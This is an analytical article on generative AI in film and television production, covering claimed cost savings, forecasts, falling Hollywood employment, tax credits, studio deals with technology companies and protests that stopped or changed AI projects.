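The dates make the claim about speed easier to believe. Amazon approved *Moses* in January, Erwin shot it in March, and the series came out in mid-May. Even if some work continued after the one-week shoot, the whole production took about four months. Erwin estimated that a conventional version would have needed six months for preparation alone.

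The crew numbered 100 and never left Los Angeles, according to the May interview, but Erwin said, according to TheWrap, that *Moses* employs 600 people there. Both figures could be true if 100 people worked on the stage and the 600 also includes everyone who worked on the series before and after the shoot. Neither figure measures how much work the series provided, because 600 people working four weeks each do the same amount of work as 100 people working 24 weeks each.

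Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes of the second season of *House of David*, told the Los Angeles Times that each episode cost less than $5 million, although studios had assumed the show needed $12 million to $15 million per episode. That would be a saving of at least 58% to 67%. But the studios' figure was their estimate for a series on the scale of *Game of Thrones*, and Erwin would not disclose the actual budgets. The second season also moved some filming from Greece to an LED wall in Los Angeles and combined AI with traditional tools, so AI can't account for the whole difference.

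Allard School of Law's *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life* reports 73 AI effects shots out of 850 in the first season, or about 9%. The second season had 400, but without that season's total, it isn't clear how much the share grew.

Erwin also called AI "more affordable" on *Young Washington*, but gave no figure. *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director* (D'Silva, 2026) reports that AI enhanced about 100 of the film's shots. Using AI to extend the river let the production avoid a dangerous stunt and a trip outside Ireland. But the production had to pay for the pool Erwin filmed in, the software and an AI team with its own producer.

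### When AI costs more

Connie He, a former Pixar storyboard artist, said that AI probably made her animated short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* more expensive. TheWrap reports that her team animated every frame and then used custom models from Google DeepMind to enhance the images in a style she had trained the models on. AI replaced very little of the usual work and added another stage.

Google, which He had joined, wanted to learn from the project, and she said saving money wasn't the aim. Her film is therefore no more typical than *Moses*. The two productions differ mainly in what AI replaced. Erwin used it to avoid building sets and traveling, while He used it to get a hand-drawn look that she could not easily have achieved otherwise.

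Failed attempts can also reduce the savings from AI. Eline van der Velden, who created Tilly Norwood, showed The Economist how to generate a 10-second clip of police arresting the character. It took four minutes. She said filming it on location would have taken half a day, but that a professional version of the AI clip would need more takes. Each extra take would reduce the time saved, and 60 takes at four minutes each would fill four hours, about half a working day. The AI version would probably still be cheaper, since it needs no crew on location.

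In a fair test, producers would randomly assign 40 similar effects shots from one film to either an AI team or a conventional team. Both teams would work to the same standard, and the producers would count rejected versions, software fees and the supervisors' time. A company as large as Netflix could run such a test on a single series.

### From one scene to a whole budget

A large saving on one task can be a small saving on a film:

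total saving = affected share of the budget × saving on that share.

If effects make up 20% of a film's budget and AI halves their cost, the film costs 10% less. The total saving can't exceed the share of the budget that AI affects, so even free effects would save this film only 20%.

In the first season of *House of David*, 9% of the effects shots used AI. If effects took up 20% of the budget and every shot cost the same, making those shots for free would have saved less than 2% of the budget. The real figure might have been higher, because a director is likely to use AI on the most expensive shots, but it would have to be more than five times as high to reach even a tenth of the budget.

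The savings that executives expect are also smaller when measured against a film's whole budget. According to McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production*, studio executives expect efficiency gains of up to 80% or 90% in effects and in making 3D digital objects. If effects take up 20% of a film's budget, gains of that size would save 16% to 18% of the budget. But executives told McKinsey that actual trials had produced gains of only 5% to 10%, and only in specific uses. Work before and after the shoot makes up about half of production spending, so even if every task in that half improved by 5% to 10%, the whole production would save 2.5% to 5%.

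The cost of AI tools reduces the saving. Deloitte predicted that the largest studios would spend less than 3% of their 2025 production budgets on generative AI tools. A film that spent 3% of its budget on them and saved 10% of its budget on effects would cost 7% less overall.

*Moses* might have saved much more than this because the method reduces spending on sets, locations, travel and shooting days as well as on effects. But AI can save 70% of a budget only if it affects at least 70% of it, and using cardboard columns presumably didn't lower Kingsley's fee much.

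### Forecasts of 30% or more

The most repeated forecast comes from Morgan Stanley's *How AI Benefits—and Threatens—the Entertainment Industry* (2025). The bank estimated that costs could fall by "as much as" 30% for companies that produce television and film. For large media companies, which also buy and license programs, it estimated that programming costs could fall by around 10%.

Morgan Stanley's 30% is thus an upper limit, and it assumes that AI will replace much of physical production with digital or virtual components and also save money on scripts, editing, sound, effects and reshoots. The bank's public summary doesn't show how much each would contribute, or whether the 30% applies to content costs or to all expenses. The bank puts content at about half of these companies' total expenses, so a 30% cut in content costs would lower total expenses by about 15%. To cut total expenses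 by 30% through content alone, content would have to become about 60% cheaper.

As others repeated the number, they left out these conditions. In August, AI Magazine (2026) printed it as a large "30%" above the statement that generative AI could cut film and television production costs by almost a third, citing Morgan Stanley.

AI studios give higher estimates. In eWeek's *AI Film Studios Are Challenging Hollywood’s Traditional Production Model* (2026), George Strompolos of the AI studio Promise estimates savings of 20% to 50% for films that combine human actors with AI. An executive producer at Obsidian, the AI studio of Ron Howard and Brian Grazer's company, estimates 30% to 40%. Both companies need investors and partners to believe such figures, although they have direct experience of making films this way.

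The consultancy Bain made a more cautious estimate during the 2023 strikes. It expected new technology to save $30 million to $40 million, or 15% to 20%, on a $200 million science fiction film. Most of that would come from LED walls and game software, which were already in use before the new video models. Bain thought these tools could halve the weeks of shooting and cut the cost of shooting days by up to two-thirds. The overall saving was smaller partly because the studio would have to spend more on building digital sets in advance.

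The table applies the formula to these forecasts. The middle column shows the result if AI affects half the budget, roughly the share spent on work before and after the shoot. The last column shows the result if AI affects 20%, about the share of American spending on original content that McKinsey thinks AI could affect by 2030.

| Forecast | Saving on the whole production | Cost cut needed if AI affects half the budget | Cost cut needed if AI affects 20% |
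|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, for a $200 million film | 15–20% | 30–40% | 75–100% |
| Morgan Stanley, upper limit | 30% | 60% | Impossible |
| Obsidian | 30–40% | 60–80% | Impossible |
| Promise | 20–50% | 40–100% | 100% at the low end, otherwise impossible |

A saving of 30% is plausible for a production that uses AI to avoid locations and large sets, but not for an ordinary drama that uses it only to clean up effects shots. A comedy set in a real kitchen also gains much less from a virtual stage than a biblical epic does. The forecasts for the whole industry therefore depend on how many films studios are willing to make the way Erwin made *Moses*.

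Cristóbal Valenzuela, who runs the AI company Runway, said a studio could make about 50 films with one $100 million budget, according to AllMind AI's *Runway CEO says AI could help Hollywood make 50 films*. Each would cost $2 million, or 98% less. That could pay for a small film but hardly for a blockbuster, whose stars alone could cost more. Zemler (2026) reported in *Inside Doug Liman's $70 Million AI-Made Movie* that Liman's *Killing Satoshi*, made with AI and starring Casey Affleck and Gal Gadot, had a $70 million budget.

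Even real savings may not produce cheaper films. One studio executive told McKinsey that when effects get cheaper, the studio spends the savings on making the film look better. Computer-generated imagery followed this pattern, with average blockbuster budgets rising by 30% over two decades in which it became routine. Lake (2025), in *TV and movies are so expensive to produce*, also doubted that AI would make a significant financial difference, and blamed the high costs on competition between streaming services.

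### Do cheaper films create jobs?

Erwin argues that high costs threaten more jobs than AI does. He says that if productions become cheaper and quicker, studios will approve more of them and employ more people in total. He answers people in Los Angeles who fear that AI will take their jobs with "What jobs?", since so much production has already left the city.

Albie Hecht, a former Nickelodeon executive, told a conference that three-dimensional animation and computer effects had created jobs despite fears similar to those about AI, according to Screen Global Production's *Hollywood experts weigh up opportunities and threats at AI conference* (2026). He said that AI can help animators who don't know how to model a digital character or give it a movable skeleton. Those animators would then be doing work that productions now pay specialists to do. The same article describes job losses as already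 affecting animation.

Critics of AI argue that the savings are mostly wages. Moneywise quotes a commentator who says that studios report saving up to 90% on productions with synthetic actors, and that the savings come from background performers, small reshoots and versions for foreign markets. Some of his examples, such as a brand's spokesperson, come from advertising, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to films. But supporters of AI describe the savings in much the same way. Bryn Mooser, co-founder of the AI studio Asteria, lists crowds, cleanup and the drawings between an animated character's main poses as tasks for AI, and people currently earn a living from all of these.

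Whether AI adds or removes work depends largely on whether the production would have existed without it. If nobody would otherwise have made *Moses*, its 20 extras gained work, but if Amazon would have filmed another epic with 200 extras instead, 180 people lost work. Erwin's account is believable for *Moses*, but it becomes less so as AI spreads to films that studios would have made anyway.

If AI cuts the work on each production by 30%, studios must make 43% more productions to provide the same amount of work. Erwin says costs can fall by 70%. If work fell by the same percentage, studios would need to make more than three times as many productions.

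Studios might not spend the savings on more productions. Netflix says it probably will, but Morgan Stanley expects much of the money to go to marketing, top talent and sports rights, which would do little for an assistant editor. Producers may not control the savings. McKinsey expects most of them to go to distributors, because many producers compete to sell to a few buyers. Seven buyers account for 84% of American content spending.

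Los Angeles could gain work even if the industry as a whole lost it. A series that films on a stage there instead of on location in Greece brings jobs to the city. AI can also do some of the slow work of separating actors from their backgrounds, which studios have often sent to India. An American union could reasonably welcome both changes, although a one-week shoot would give its members much less work than the months on location it replaced.

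The actors' contract does little to protect that work, because a producer who saves money by building fewer sets and shooting for fewer days owes the actors nothing. Set builders and camera crews lose the most from a shorter shoot, and their limits on AI are even weaker.

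## Industry finances, jobs and ownership

American film and video producers employed 289,100 people in October 2022 and 185,200 in February 2026, a fall of 36%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026). The dates and places of the losses point mostly to causes other than generative AI, which studios adopted during the same years. The contraction still affected the protests by giving studios more reason to cut costs and leaving workers less able to afford a strike.

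### When the jobs disappeared

| Month | Jobs in film and video production | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 289,100 | Peak |
| April 2023 | 251,800 | Last month before the writers' strike |
| October 2023 | 204,100 | Actors still on strike |
| February 2024 | 232,800 | Highest point after the strikes |
| December 2024 | 200,600 | Last month before Netflix's first year of AI footage on screen |
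| February 2026 | 185,200 | Preliminary figure |

More than a third of the loss came before the writers' strike began. Employment dropped to 233,400 in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, then partly recovered in the spring. By the end of 2024, 85% of the loss had happened. Studios had barely begun to use video models by then, so those models can hardly have caused most of the fall, though some studios were using AI and a few may have delayed hiring because they expected cheaper tools.

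AI could have played a larger part after February 2024. Producers cut another 47,600 jobs over the next two years, about a fifth of the total, when a recovery from the strikes might have been expected.

Payroll figures exclude self-employed people. An index that counts both them and cinema staff, published in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Information* (2026), fell 16% between 2022 and 2025. Payroll jobs in production and cinemas together fell about 21% over the same period, so some people who lost a payroll job probably kept working as freelancers.

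More recent figures cover film, cinemas and music together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* lists about 328,400 jobs in these businesses in October 2026, close to July's 330,400. Their unemployment rate rose from 7.9% to 19.3% between those months. Much of that rise may be noise, because the rate comes from a household survey that reaches few film workers, and employers reported almost no change in jobs.

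### The end of the streaming boom

Axios attributes the losses in film and music to the end of the streaming boom, mergers, and production leaving the United States. It considers AI too simple an explanation.

Streaming companies ordered huge numbers of series to win subscribers, then cut back when investors wanted profits. According to a Los Angeles County study reported in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026), American production of streaming series rose from 260 in 2019 to 539 in 2022, then fell to 414 in 2025. Employment also peaked in 2022, so the decline looks worse when measured from that year than from 2019, although production employment is now well below its 2019 level too.

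ProdPro's *2026 TV & Film Industry Outlook Report* (2026) estimates that companies also committed 23% less money to scripted series in 2025 than in 2022. The number of films starting production rose 19% in 2025, but almost all the growth was in films with budgets under $40 million. ProdPro, which sells production data, estimates the budgets with a model, so its totals are approximate.

### Work moving to cheaper places

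The unions commissioned a study from Ernst & Young on where the major American studios film. Between 1999 and 2024, the share of the studios' film spending that went to films shot at least partly in the United States fell from 74% to 42% (Fuster, *Hollywood Spends More Than Half of Its Film Budgets Outside the US*, 2026). The share of television episodes shot there fell from 96% to 70% (Labor Heritage Foundation, *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink*, 2026). The unions want a federal tax incentive, which gave them a reason to publicize a decline, but the decline started more than 20 years before generative AI reached film sets.

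The shift of production abroad also continued into 2025. ProdPro estimates that spending on productions with budgets of at least $40 million fell 20% in the United States that year and rose 15% in the United Kingdom. Executives told the company that they make about 70% of their films and series in the cheapest suitable location.

Los Angeles also lost work to other parts of the United States. Hall reports that the county's share of streaming series fell from 34.6% in 2019 to 23.6% in 2025. Because the national total grew, the county still had about 98 series in 2025, up from 90 in 2019, but it would have had 143 if it had kept its share. The county's film and television businesses averaged 92,454 payroll jobs in 2025, down 36.3% from their 2022 peak.

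FilmLA, the nonprofit that coordinates film permits in the area, counts shoot days, the days when a crew films on location. The total fell from 36,792 in 2022 (Fortune, 2026) to 19,694 in 2025 (FilmLA, *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum*). In May 2026, after a rise of nearly 11%, Luminate (2026) thought a recovery seemed to be under way. But shoot days were 12.7% lower in the second quarter than a year earlier, according to *Film, Television Projects Falter but Tax Credits Bring in New Work* (2026), and 4.8% lower in the third.

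The count of shoot days covers only location filming. A series shot on a virtual stage, like Erwin's *Moses*, employs people in Los Angeles but adds little or nothing to the count. If more producers copied his method, the count would fall even if no work left the city.

California's expanded tax credit is the best evidence of how much location costs matter. Projects with the credit filmed for 505 days in the third quarter of 2026, up from 242 a year earlier, according to *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026). Comedies, many of which had just become eligible, went from 79 days to 192. The CBS drama *Tracker* moved from British Columbia to Los Angeles, where the same AI tools were available, and its showrunner said the credit had made the move possible.

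Commercials aren't eligible for the credit, and their shoot days fell 15.9%. AI might explain the drop, since advertisers can replace a short shoot with generated footage more easily than a studio can replace a series. The drop might equally be due to commercials moving to cheaper cities.

The property firm CBRE's *2026 Tri-State Film & Television Report* found that the New York area was the only major American market where production starts had returned to pre-strike levels. New York studios work under the same main union contracts as those in Hollywood and can buy the same software, so their recovery would be hard to explain if AI were the main reason for fewer productions elsewhere.

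### Tax credits compared with AI

In ProdPro's survey, 65% of executives named tax incentives among their three main ways to contain costs. They planned to use AI on an average of 32% of their 2026 projects, barely more than the 29% planned a year earlier.

Their preference makes sense. Studios and unions are jointly lobbying Congress for a 20% federal credit that producers could add to state credits, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Unions and Industry Unite Behind U.S. Production Incentive* (2026). On $50 million of eligible spending, the credit would return $10 million. The trials described to McKinsey produced efficiency gains of 5% to 10% in particular uses of AI. Even if those gains applied to the whole $50 million, a producer would save only $2.5 million to $5 million.

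A tax credit also reduces the savings from replacing people with AI. A producer with a 20% credit who uses AI to avoid $1 million in eligible wages loses $200,000 in credits, and so saves $800,000 before paying for the software. Credits for local wages therefore slightly discourage the use of AI, although they were not designed to do so.

### Why falling employment doesn't measure AI's effect

Total employment depends on three things that can change separately:

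American jobs = productions × share made in the United States × workers on each production.

The number of television jobs in the United States can fall because studios make fewer series after the streaming boom, film more of them abroad, or replace some of the workers on each with AI. Suppose studios make 500 series a year, film 70% of them in the United States and employ 200 people on each, for a total of 70,000 US jobs. If they cut back to 400 series and film 60% at home, only 48,000 jobs remain, a fall of 31% even if AI replaces no one. If only 43,200 jobs remained, each series would be employing 180 people. AI might account for the loss of 20 jobs per series, but so might shorter seasons or smaller budgets.

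Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, makes a more careful case for AI's influence. American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, nearly half of them in film and music. He concedes that AI's effect is hard to separate from those of mergers, offshoring and social media, partly because companies hide their AI use to protect their copyrights and avoid criticism. He thinks the clearest evidence is that every kind of digital art is losing jobs while live entertainment is growing.

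That pattern fits AI, but it fits the other causes equally well, because a concert in Chicago can't move to Budapest and watching clips on a phone is a poor substitute for going to one. Two days later, *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reported a loss of the same size, and its headline attributed the loss to AI without qualification.

Productivity figures can also be misleading. Output per hour in film and music rose 21% in 2023, probably because the strikes cut working hours while companies kept earning money from films and series they had already finished. Output per hour could also rise like this if a new technology were replacing workers.

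Payroll records for individual productions would be much better evidence. AI can shorten a shoot but can't prepare the crew's meals, so if it were the main cause of the job losses, the number of effects artists and assistant editors on similar series should have fallen faster than the number of drivers and caterers. If work had moved abroad, all of these groups should have lost jobs together. The county study offers slight evidence of the second pattern. The number of local film and television businesses, which include prop houses and caterers as well as post-production companies, fell 17.2% between 2021 and 2025.

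AI may still have cost some people their jobs. Losing a few thousand jobs among storyboard and effects artists would be serious for those crafts but would not show up in a national total that moves by 10,000 or more in a month.

### Debt and mergers

Mergers also put pressure on studios to cut costs. If Paramount Skydance buys Warner Bros. Discovery, the combined company would owe about $82 billion and seek more than $6 billion in savings, according to the Los Angeles County Department of Economic Opportunity's *LA County Releases Interim Report on Potential Economic and Workforce Impacts* (2026). Each percentage point of interest on that debt would cost about $820 million a year. The savings target is about 14% of ProdPro's estimate of the total that the companies it tracks committed to productions worldwide in 2025.

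Most of the $6 billion would probably come from offices. The county found about 2,495 local positions, mainly in corporate functions, that might overlap between the two companies, but stressed that it was not forecasting layoffs. Adam Fowler, whose firm did the analysis, said the combined company might even make more films and series, but he doubted that Los Angeles would get much of that work.

A company under this kind of pressure has an obvious reason to try AI, but lenders want predictable savings. Closing a duplicate accounting department saves money more reliably than an AI effects method that works well on some shots and badly on others.

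### A strong year at the box office

Cinemas did well in 2026. *Wall Street Bets on Box Office Resurgence* (Lafayette, 2026) described a "tremendous" year led by *Spider-Man: Brand New Day* and *The Odyssey*, and reported optimism about cinemas among investors. The year can't be called a record yet because December's ticket sales are still to come. Higher ticket prices would also explain part of any record in dollars.

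Good ticket sales relieve only some of the pressure on studios. Cinemas keep roughly half the money, and a few hits earn much of the rest. About two-thirds of the production spending that ProdPro tracks goes to series, which sell no tickets. In the summer when those two films were in cinemas, there was still less location filming in Los Angeles than a year earlier.

Studios take months or years to turn higher revenue into new productions, so the effect may come later. American production spending was already roughly steady at $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to TheWrap's *US Finally Stems the Bleeding in Film Production* (2026).

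Studios were still under pressure to cut costs in 2026, but that doesn't fully explain why they adopted AI. Netflix, which reported the most AI use, was spending more on content and growing, though its growth was slower than investors wanted. Companies that aren't short of money can also adopt AI, because they can afford to buy an AI company and experiment.

### Competition for viewers

Studios also compete with video that others make for far less than studios would have to spend to match it. The television producer Evan Shapiro calculated that people aged 13 to 54 in the United States and seven other large markets spend more time on YouTube than on everything made by Disney, Fox, Paramount, NBCUniversal and Warner Bros. Discovery combined, The Economist reported. His comparison leaves out Netflix and Amazon, as well as people over 54, who watch a lot of traditional television. But Nielsen,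 which includes older viewers, found that YouTube accounted for 12.5% of viewing on American television sets in May 2025, compared with 7.5% for Netflix.

YouTube pays most of its creators a share of advertising revenue after people have watched. A studio pays for a series before anyone has seen it and loses the money if nobody watches. Cheaper production would let a studio take more of these risks.

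Micro-dramas were still a small part of the American industry. Only 8% of the freelance crew members in ProdPro's survey had worked on one in 2025, and for most of them, micro-dramas made up less than a tenth of their work. FilmLA's category for online content, which includes micro-dramas, grew 16.3% in the third quarter of 2026 to 556 shoot days, more than the total for feature films.

However, AI may not help studios against these rivals, because the rivals can use it too. Studios have long been able to show things that amateurs could not afford to film, and AI weakens that advantage. In February 2026, a realistic clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop spread online. It was made with Seedance 2.0, a video model from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Disney, Paramount and others demanded that ByteDance stop what they called copyright infringement, and ByteDance added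 safeguards.

### Technology companies enter production

Some studios bought or rented AI from technology companies, while others took their money:

- **Netflix** paid almost $600 million for InterPositive, which the actor and director Ben Affleck led.
- **A24**, the independent studio behind *Backrooms*, received about $75 million from Google DeepMind in June 2026 as part of a partnership to develop AI tools.
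- **Lionsgate** remained independent and had Runway build its custom model.
- **Disney** agreed in December 2025 to license characters such as Mickey Mouse for OpenAI's video model Sora. The deal collapsed in March 2026, when OpenAI shut the model down.

Disney's experience shows the risk of relying on another company's model, and Netflix's purchase of InterPositive is one way to avoid it. The purchase also gives Netflix reason to use InterPositive's tools even on titles where they save only a little more than they cost to run, because leaving them idle wouldn't recover the purchase price. If the tools saved $1 million per title, a figure invented for illustration, Netflix would need to use them on 600 titles to recover that price.

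Amazon has the widest reach. It owns the MGM studio and the Prime Video streaming service, and its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computing power to many of the other big studios. An AWS executive called AWS the "invisible backbone" of entertainment. AWS and MGM run the GenAI Creators' Fund, which encourages filmmakers to use AI. The fund supported *Punky Duck*, the animated series that its director gave up.

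Google owns YouTube, has invested in A24, and makes the Veo video models, which are popular in Hollywood. It can therefore earn money both from a studio's attempt to compete with YouTube and from YouTube's success.

### Why a seller of computing can gain when a film doesn't

Video models need a lot of computing power. The Economist suggests that AWS may be promoting AI in Hollywood partly to earn a return on its data centers, and that Google may have similar reasons.

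If an independent studio pays $1 million for computing and saves $900,000 on effects and locations, it loses $100,000 and will probably go back to the old method. But if the studio belongs to the company that sells the computing, and that company spends only $700,000 to provide it, the group gains $200,000. If the customer is a rival studio, the seller makes $300,000 whether or not the studio saves anything. The seller might even accept a loss on its own series if the series helps it win other studios as customers.

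The profit is extra only if the computing would otherwise have stood idle. When data centers are full, another customer would have paid for it. Film is also a small market. If every company ProdPro tracks spent 3% of its production budget on AI tools, the most Deloitte expected of the largest studios in 2025, the total would be about $1.2 billion, compared with AWS's 2024 revenue of more than $100 billion. The company's interest in Hollywood may have more to do with publicity, since a biblical epic advertises a video model better than a corporate training film does.

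### What the contraction does to a strike

When profits are thin, small savings matter more. A series that costs $50 million and earns $52 million makes a profit of $2 million, so cutting its costs by 4% doubles the profit. If the series earned $70 million, the same cut would raise the profit by only 10%, and the studio might decide the saving wasn't worth a fight with the crew or the fans.

Workers, meanwhile, have less to live on during a strike. In a January 2026 ProdPro survey, crew members reported an average of six months since their last film or television job. A stoppage as long as the 2023 writers' strike would have extended that to about eleven months. The respondents came from several countries and chose to take part, so the average may not be typical of Hollywood. The immediate loss of wages in a strike falls on those who still have jobs, whose earnings support the health plans.

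The industry's contraction weakens studios too. A company with $82 billion in debt needs steady releases to pay its lenders, and executives in the same survey rated the likelihood of a major strike in 2026 at 4.3 out of 10. These pressures help explain why the studios paid for longer contracts even though many union members were short of work.

The studios bargain together, but a strike would hurt some more than others. A long one could seriously damage a heavily indebted company that makes little except films and television. Amazon could hold out much longer because it would still be selling groceries and cloud computing.

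## AI projects that were stopped or changed, and what stopped them

Between 2024 and 2026, opponents of AI mounted several online campaigns against individual AI projects. Anyone could join these for free, whereas a strike costs its participants months of pay. A few of the projects were later dropped. How much credit a campaign deserves depends on who could stop the project and what they risked by continuing.

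### Two BuzzFeed characters and a duck

On May 27, 2026, Amazon announced three animated series from its fund for creators who work with AI. By May 29, Jorge Gutierrez, who directed *The Book of Life*, had said he would leave the program and not make *Punky Duck*, one of the three.

His posts and statements from that week appear in Bleeding Cool's *Jorge R. Gutierrez Cutting Ties with Amazon/AI Animation Program*. At first he defended the series as an experiment in which artists would drive the technology. He said he had spent years developing projects at the older studios, while Amazon approved *Punky Duck* within two months of his first pitch. On Thursday he told angry fans that he would leave the comments open but report death threats, including threats against his family. On Friday he apologized and promised to do better.

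The timing makes it very likely that Gutierrez withdrew because of the backlash, but it's unclear which part of it made him do so. Lang noted that Gutierrez had not said what prompted the decision. If he withdrew because of the death threats, *Punky Duck* is poor evidence of what lawful protest can achieve.

Gutierrez was also under pressure from his peers. The voice actor Billy West told him that he was a good man but that using AI would make him "a soul stealer", according to mxdwn. Kotaku connected the withdrawal to a day of pointed posts by Guillermo del Toro, who had produced *The Book of Life*. Gutierrez had criticized generative AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to TheWrap's *Jorge Gutierrez Drops Out of Amazon’s GenAI Series After Backlash*, and was developing a Speedy Gonzales film at Warner Bros. He lost one series by leaving Amazon's program, but staying might have made it harder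 to find artists willing to work with him on anything else.

Amazon kept the other two series. One, *Cupcake & Friends*, uses a character that Loryn Brantz created while she worked at BuzzFeed, which owns the character. In Cartoon Brew's *‘Good Advice Cupcake’ Creator Loryn Brantz Condemns BuzzFeed’s AI Animation Plans*, Brantz said BuzzFeed had repeatedly assured her it would do nothing with the character without her input. She had pleaded with its chief executive, Jonah Peretti, to stay out of the Amazon program, and she called for a boycott when he did not. BuzzFeed answered that it had invited her to take part, that people would do the writing and animation with AI as a tool, and that her opposition could not determine what it did with its own property.

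BuzzFeed had backed down in a similar dispute less than three months earlier. On March 5, Kyra Kupetsky, who created its web series *Chikn Nuggit*, quit because the company planned to feed the show into AI for another project. Fans said they would stop watching BuzzFeed's shows. Within days, Kupetsky announced that BuzzFeed would leave the show out of the project and that she would stay, according to The Daily Dot's *Bullying works* (2026).

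Neither Kupetsky nor Brantz could veto BuzzFeed's plans. But Kupetsky was still making a popular show, so BuzzFeed risked losing her work as well as some viewers. Brantz had already left, and by the time she spoke out BuzzFeed had announced a series with Amazon, which would have made a retreat more awkward. Even Kupetsky's success may have been narrow, since she said only that BuzzFeed would not use her character. The AI project may have gone ahead with others. If it became *Cupcake & Friends*, which nobody has confirmed, her protest only led BuzzFeed to use AI with a different character.

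### The AI actress and the agents

In September 2025, Eline van der Velden told a summit in Zurich that an agency would sign her AI actress, Tilly Norwood, within months. Melissa Barrera was among the actors who directed their objections at agents, and she urged actors to leave any agent who signed the character, according to The Independent's *Stars speak out after AI actress attracts agency interest*. SAG-AFTRA called Norwood the output of a computer program trained on performers' work without permission or pay. It also reminded producers that they must give notice and bargain before using a synthetic performer, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*.

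Two large agencies, WME and Gersh, publicly refused to represent the AI actress Tilly Norwood. In TheWrap's *WME Won’t Sign AI Actress Tilly Norwood, Leaders Say* (2025), WME co-chairman Richard Weitz said, "We represent humans." He added that nobody had approached WME about representing Norwood. WME's president, Mark Shapiro, expected an AI actor to arrive at some point. Gersh's president, Leslie Siebert, called Norwood "frightening" but thought the issue would keep coming up.

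Agents were a well-chosen target because they live on commissions from human clients. An agency that signed Norwood would have risked losing those clients for a character with no film roles. No major agency is known to have signed it by late 2026, though protest may not be the only reason. Van der Velden acknowledged to TheWrap that the early videos of Norwood looked rough. TheWrap also reported that the anger subsided quickly.

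Van der Velden's company, Particle6, doesn't need an agent to cast its own character, Tilly Norwood. In July 2026 it announced that Norwood would star in *Misaligned*, a feature film about an AI being with no life experience but access to other people's childhoods, according to WDEF's *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*. Human directors, writers and editors will work with AI specialists on the film. Van der Velden's talent studio, Xicoia, has also hired a former Amazon Prime Video executive, IBC reported.

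The film was still in development. If a producer bound by the actors' 2026 contract made it, Norwood's role would be among the easier ones to justify, because the character is artificial in the story too. But Particle6 is British. According to The Express Tribune (2026), van der Velden said Norwood's first reception in the UK was positive, while American responses were far more hostile. She attributed this to the size of the American industry and actors' fear for their livelihoods. Those actors could influence American agents much more easily than they could influence a British production company.

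### A canceled premiere and a prizewinner

The Swiss director Peter Luisi made the feature film *The Last Screenwriter* from a script by ChatGPT. The Prince Charles Cinema in London agreed to host its premiere in June 2024, then canceled after about 200 complaints, saying many customers were concerned about the use of AI in place of a writer. The cinema had little to gain from one screening and depends on film enthusiasts who come back every week. But the film was already finished, and its makers released it online for free. The cancellation probably brought it more publicity than the premiere would have.

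*The Brutalist* was also finished when people objected, in January 2025, to the use of AI on its lead actors' Hungarian accents. The director, Brady Corbet, replied that the performances were the actors' own and that the software had only refined certain vowels and letters. The film was already in cinemas, and the main decision left was the Oscar vote. It won three awards in March, including best actor for Adrien Brody, whose accent had been part of the dispute.

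The film lost best picture. The controversy may have reduced its votes, but most nominees lose without any controversy. The awards also don't show that voters approved of AI in general, since many may have considered a few corrected vowels trivial.

### What the Oscars allow

In April 2025 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, adopted a rule that AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination. It told voters to consider how central a human was to the creative work. Its stricter rules for the 2027 ceremony, announced in May 2026, limit acting awards to roles that humans demonstrably performed, with their consent, and writing awards to screenplays with human authors.

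Tilly Norwood therefore cannot be nominated for *Misaligned*, and a script like the one for *The Last Screenwriter* is ineligible. Brody's performance would presumably still qualify, because he gave it himself. A film with AI-generated scenery can still compete for best picture.

The Academy's rules matter most to people who make films partly in the hope of winning awards. They give a well-known screenwriter a new reason not to let a chatbot write a draft, but a micro-drama producer loses nothing by using one. The protests may have led indirectly to the rules, since the Academy's members are film professionals who had spent three years arguing about AI, and many belong to the unions that went on strike.

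### A24 and the famous directors

A24's deal with Google disappointed many of the studio's devoted fans. Its communications chief, Sophia Shin, defended the studio to Wired, saying it would rather have a seat at the table than stay on the sidelines, The A.V. Club reported. A24 is not known to have changed the deal.

Fans have little influence over a company like A24, because someone who dislikes the Google deal may still want to see the next film. Directors could hurt the studio more by taking their films elsewhere. Kane Parsons, who directed A24's hit *Backrooms*, wants AI to disappear, but no prominent director is known to have left the studio over the deal.

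Directors also disagree about AI. The Economist reported that Christopher Nolan called it a Trojan Horse and urged skepticism about its champions' motives. George Lucas compared its opponents to people who once objected to cars as more dangerous than horses. Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, called for an AI protagonist. That went too far even for Jon Erwin, the director of *Moses*, who told TheWrap that working with actors was his "line in the sand".

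People who make such statements often risk very little. Lucas, for example, sold his company to Disney in 2012 and has no studio to run or crew to lose. But the statements may still influence others. Cartoon Brew reported that when Gutierrez joined Amazon's program, some critics worried less about one cartoon than about a respected artist making AI animation look acceptable.

The same worry arose when Martin Scorsese endorsed AI for previsualization in June 2026. The Art Directors Guild, an IATSE branch whose members include storyboard artists, objected. *AI Got Martin Scorsese and the Art Directors Guild Isn't Happy* (Tolleson, 2026) opens like a death announcement. Scorsese is not known to have withdrawn his endorsement, although Gutierrez had given up within two days under criticism from his peers.

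The two men differ in ways that could explain this. Scorsese was 83 and was unlikely to have trouble finding collaborators. He was also using AI to plan shots, while Amazon wanted AI to help make the finished cartoon. But storyboard artists lose work when a director generates the boards with AI, even if audiences never see them.

### A campaign without a project

In January 2026, hundreds of artists, including Scarlett Johansson and Cate Blanchett, signed a statement accusing technology companies of training AI on creative work without permission. The statement was part of the "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign, organized by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists' groups and entertainment organizations. The campaign did not target any one film, and the signatories wanted companies to license the work they used, not to stop building AI.

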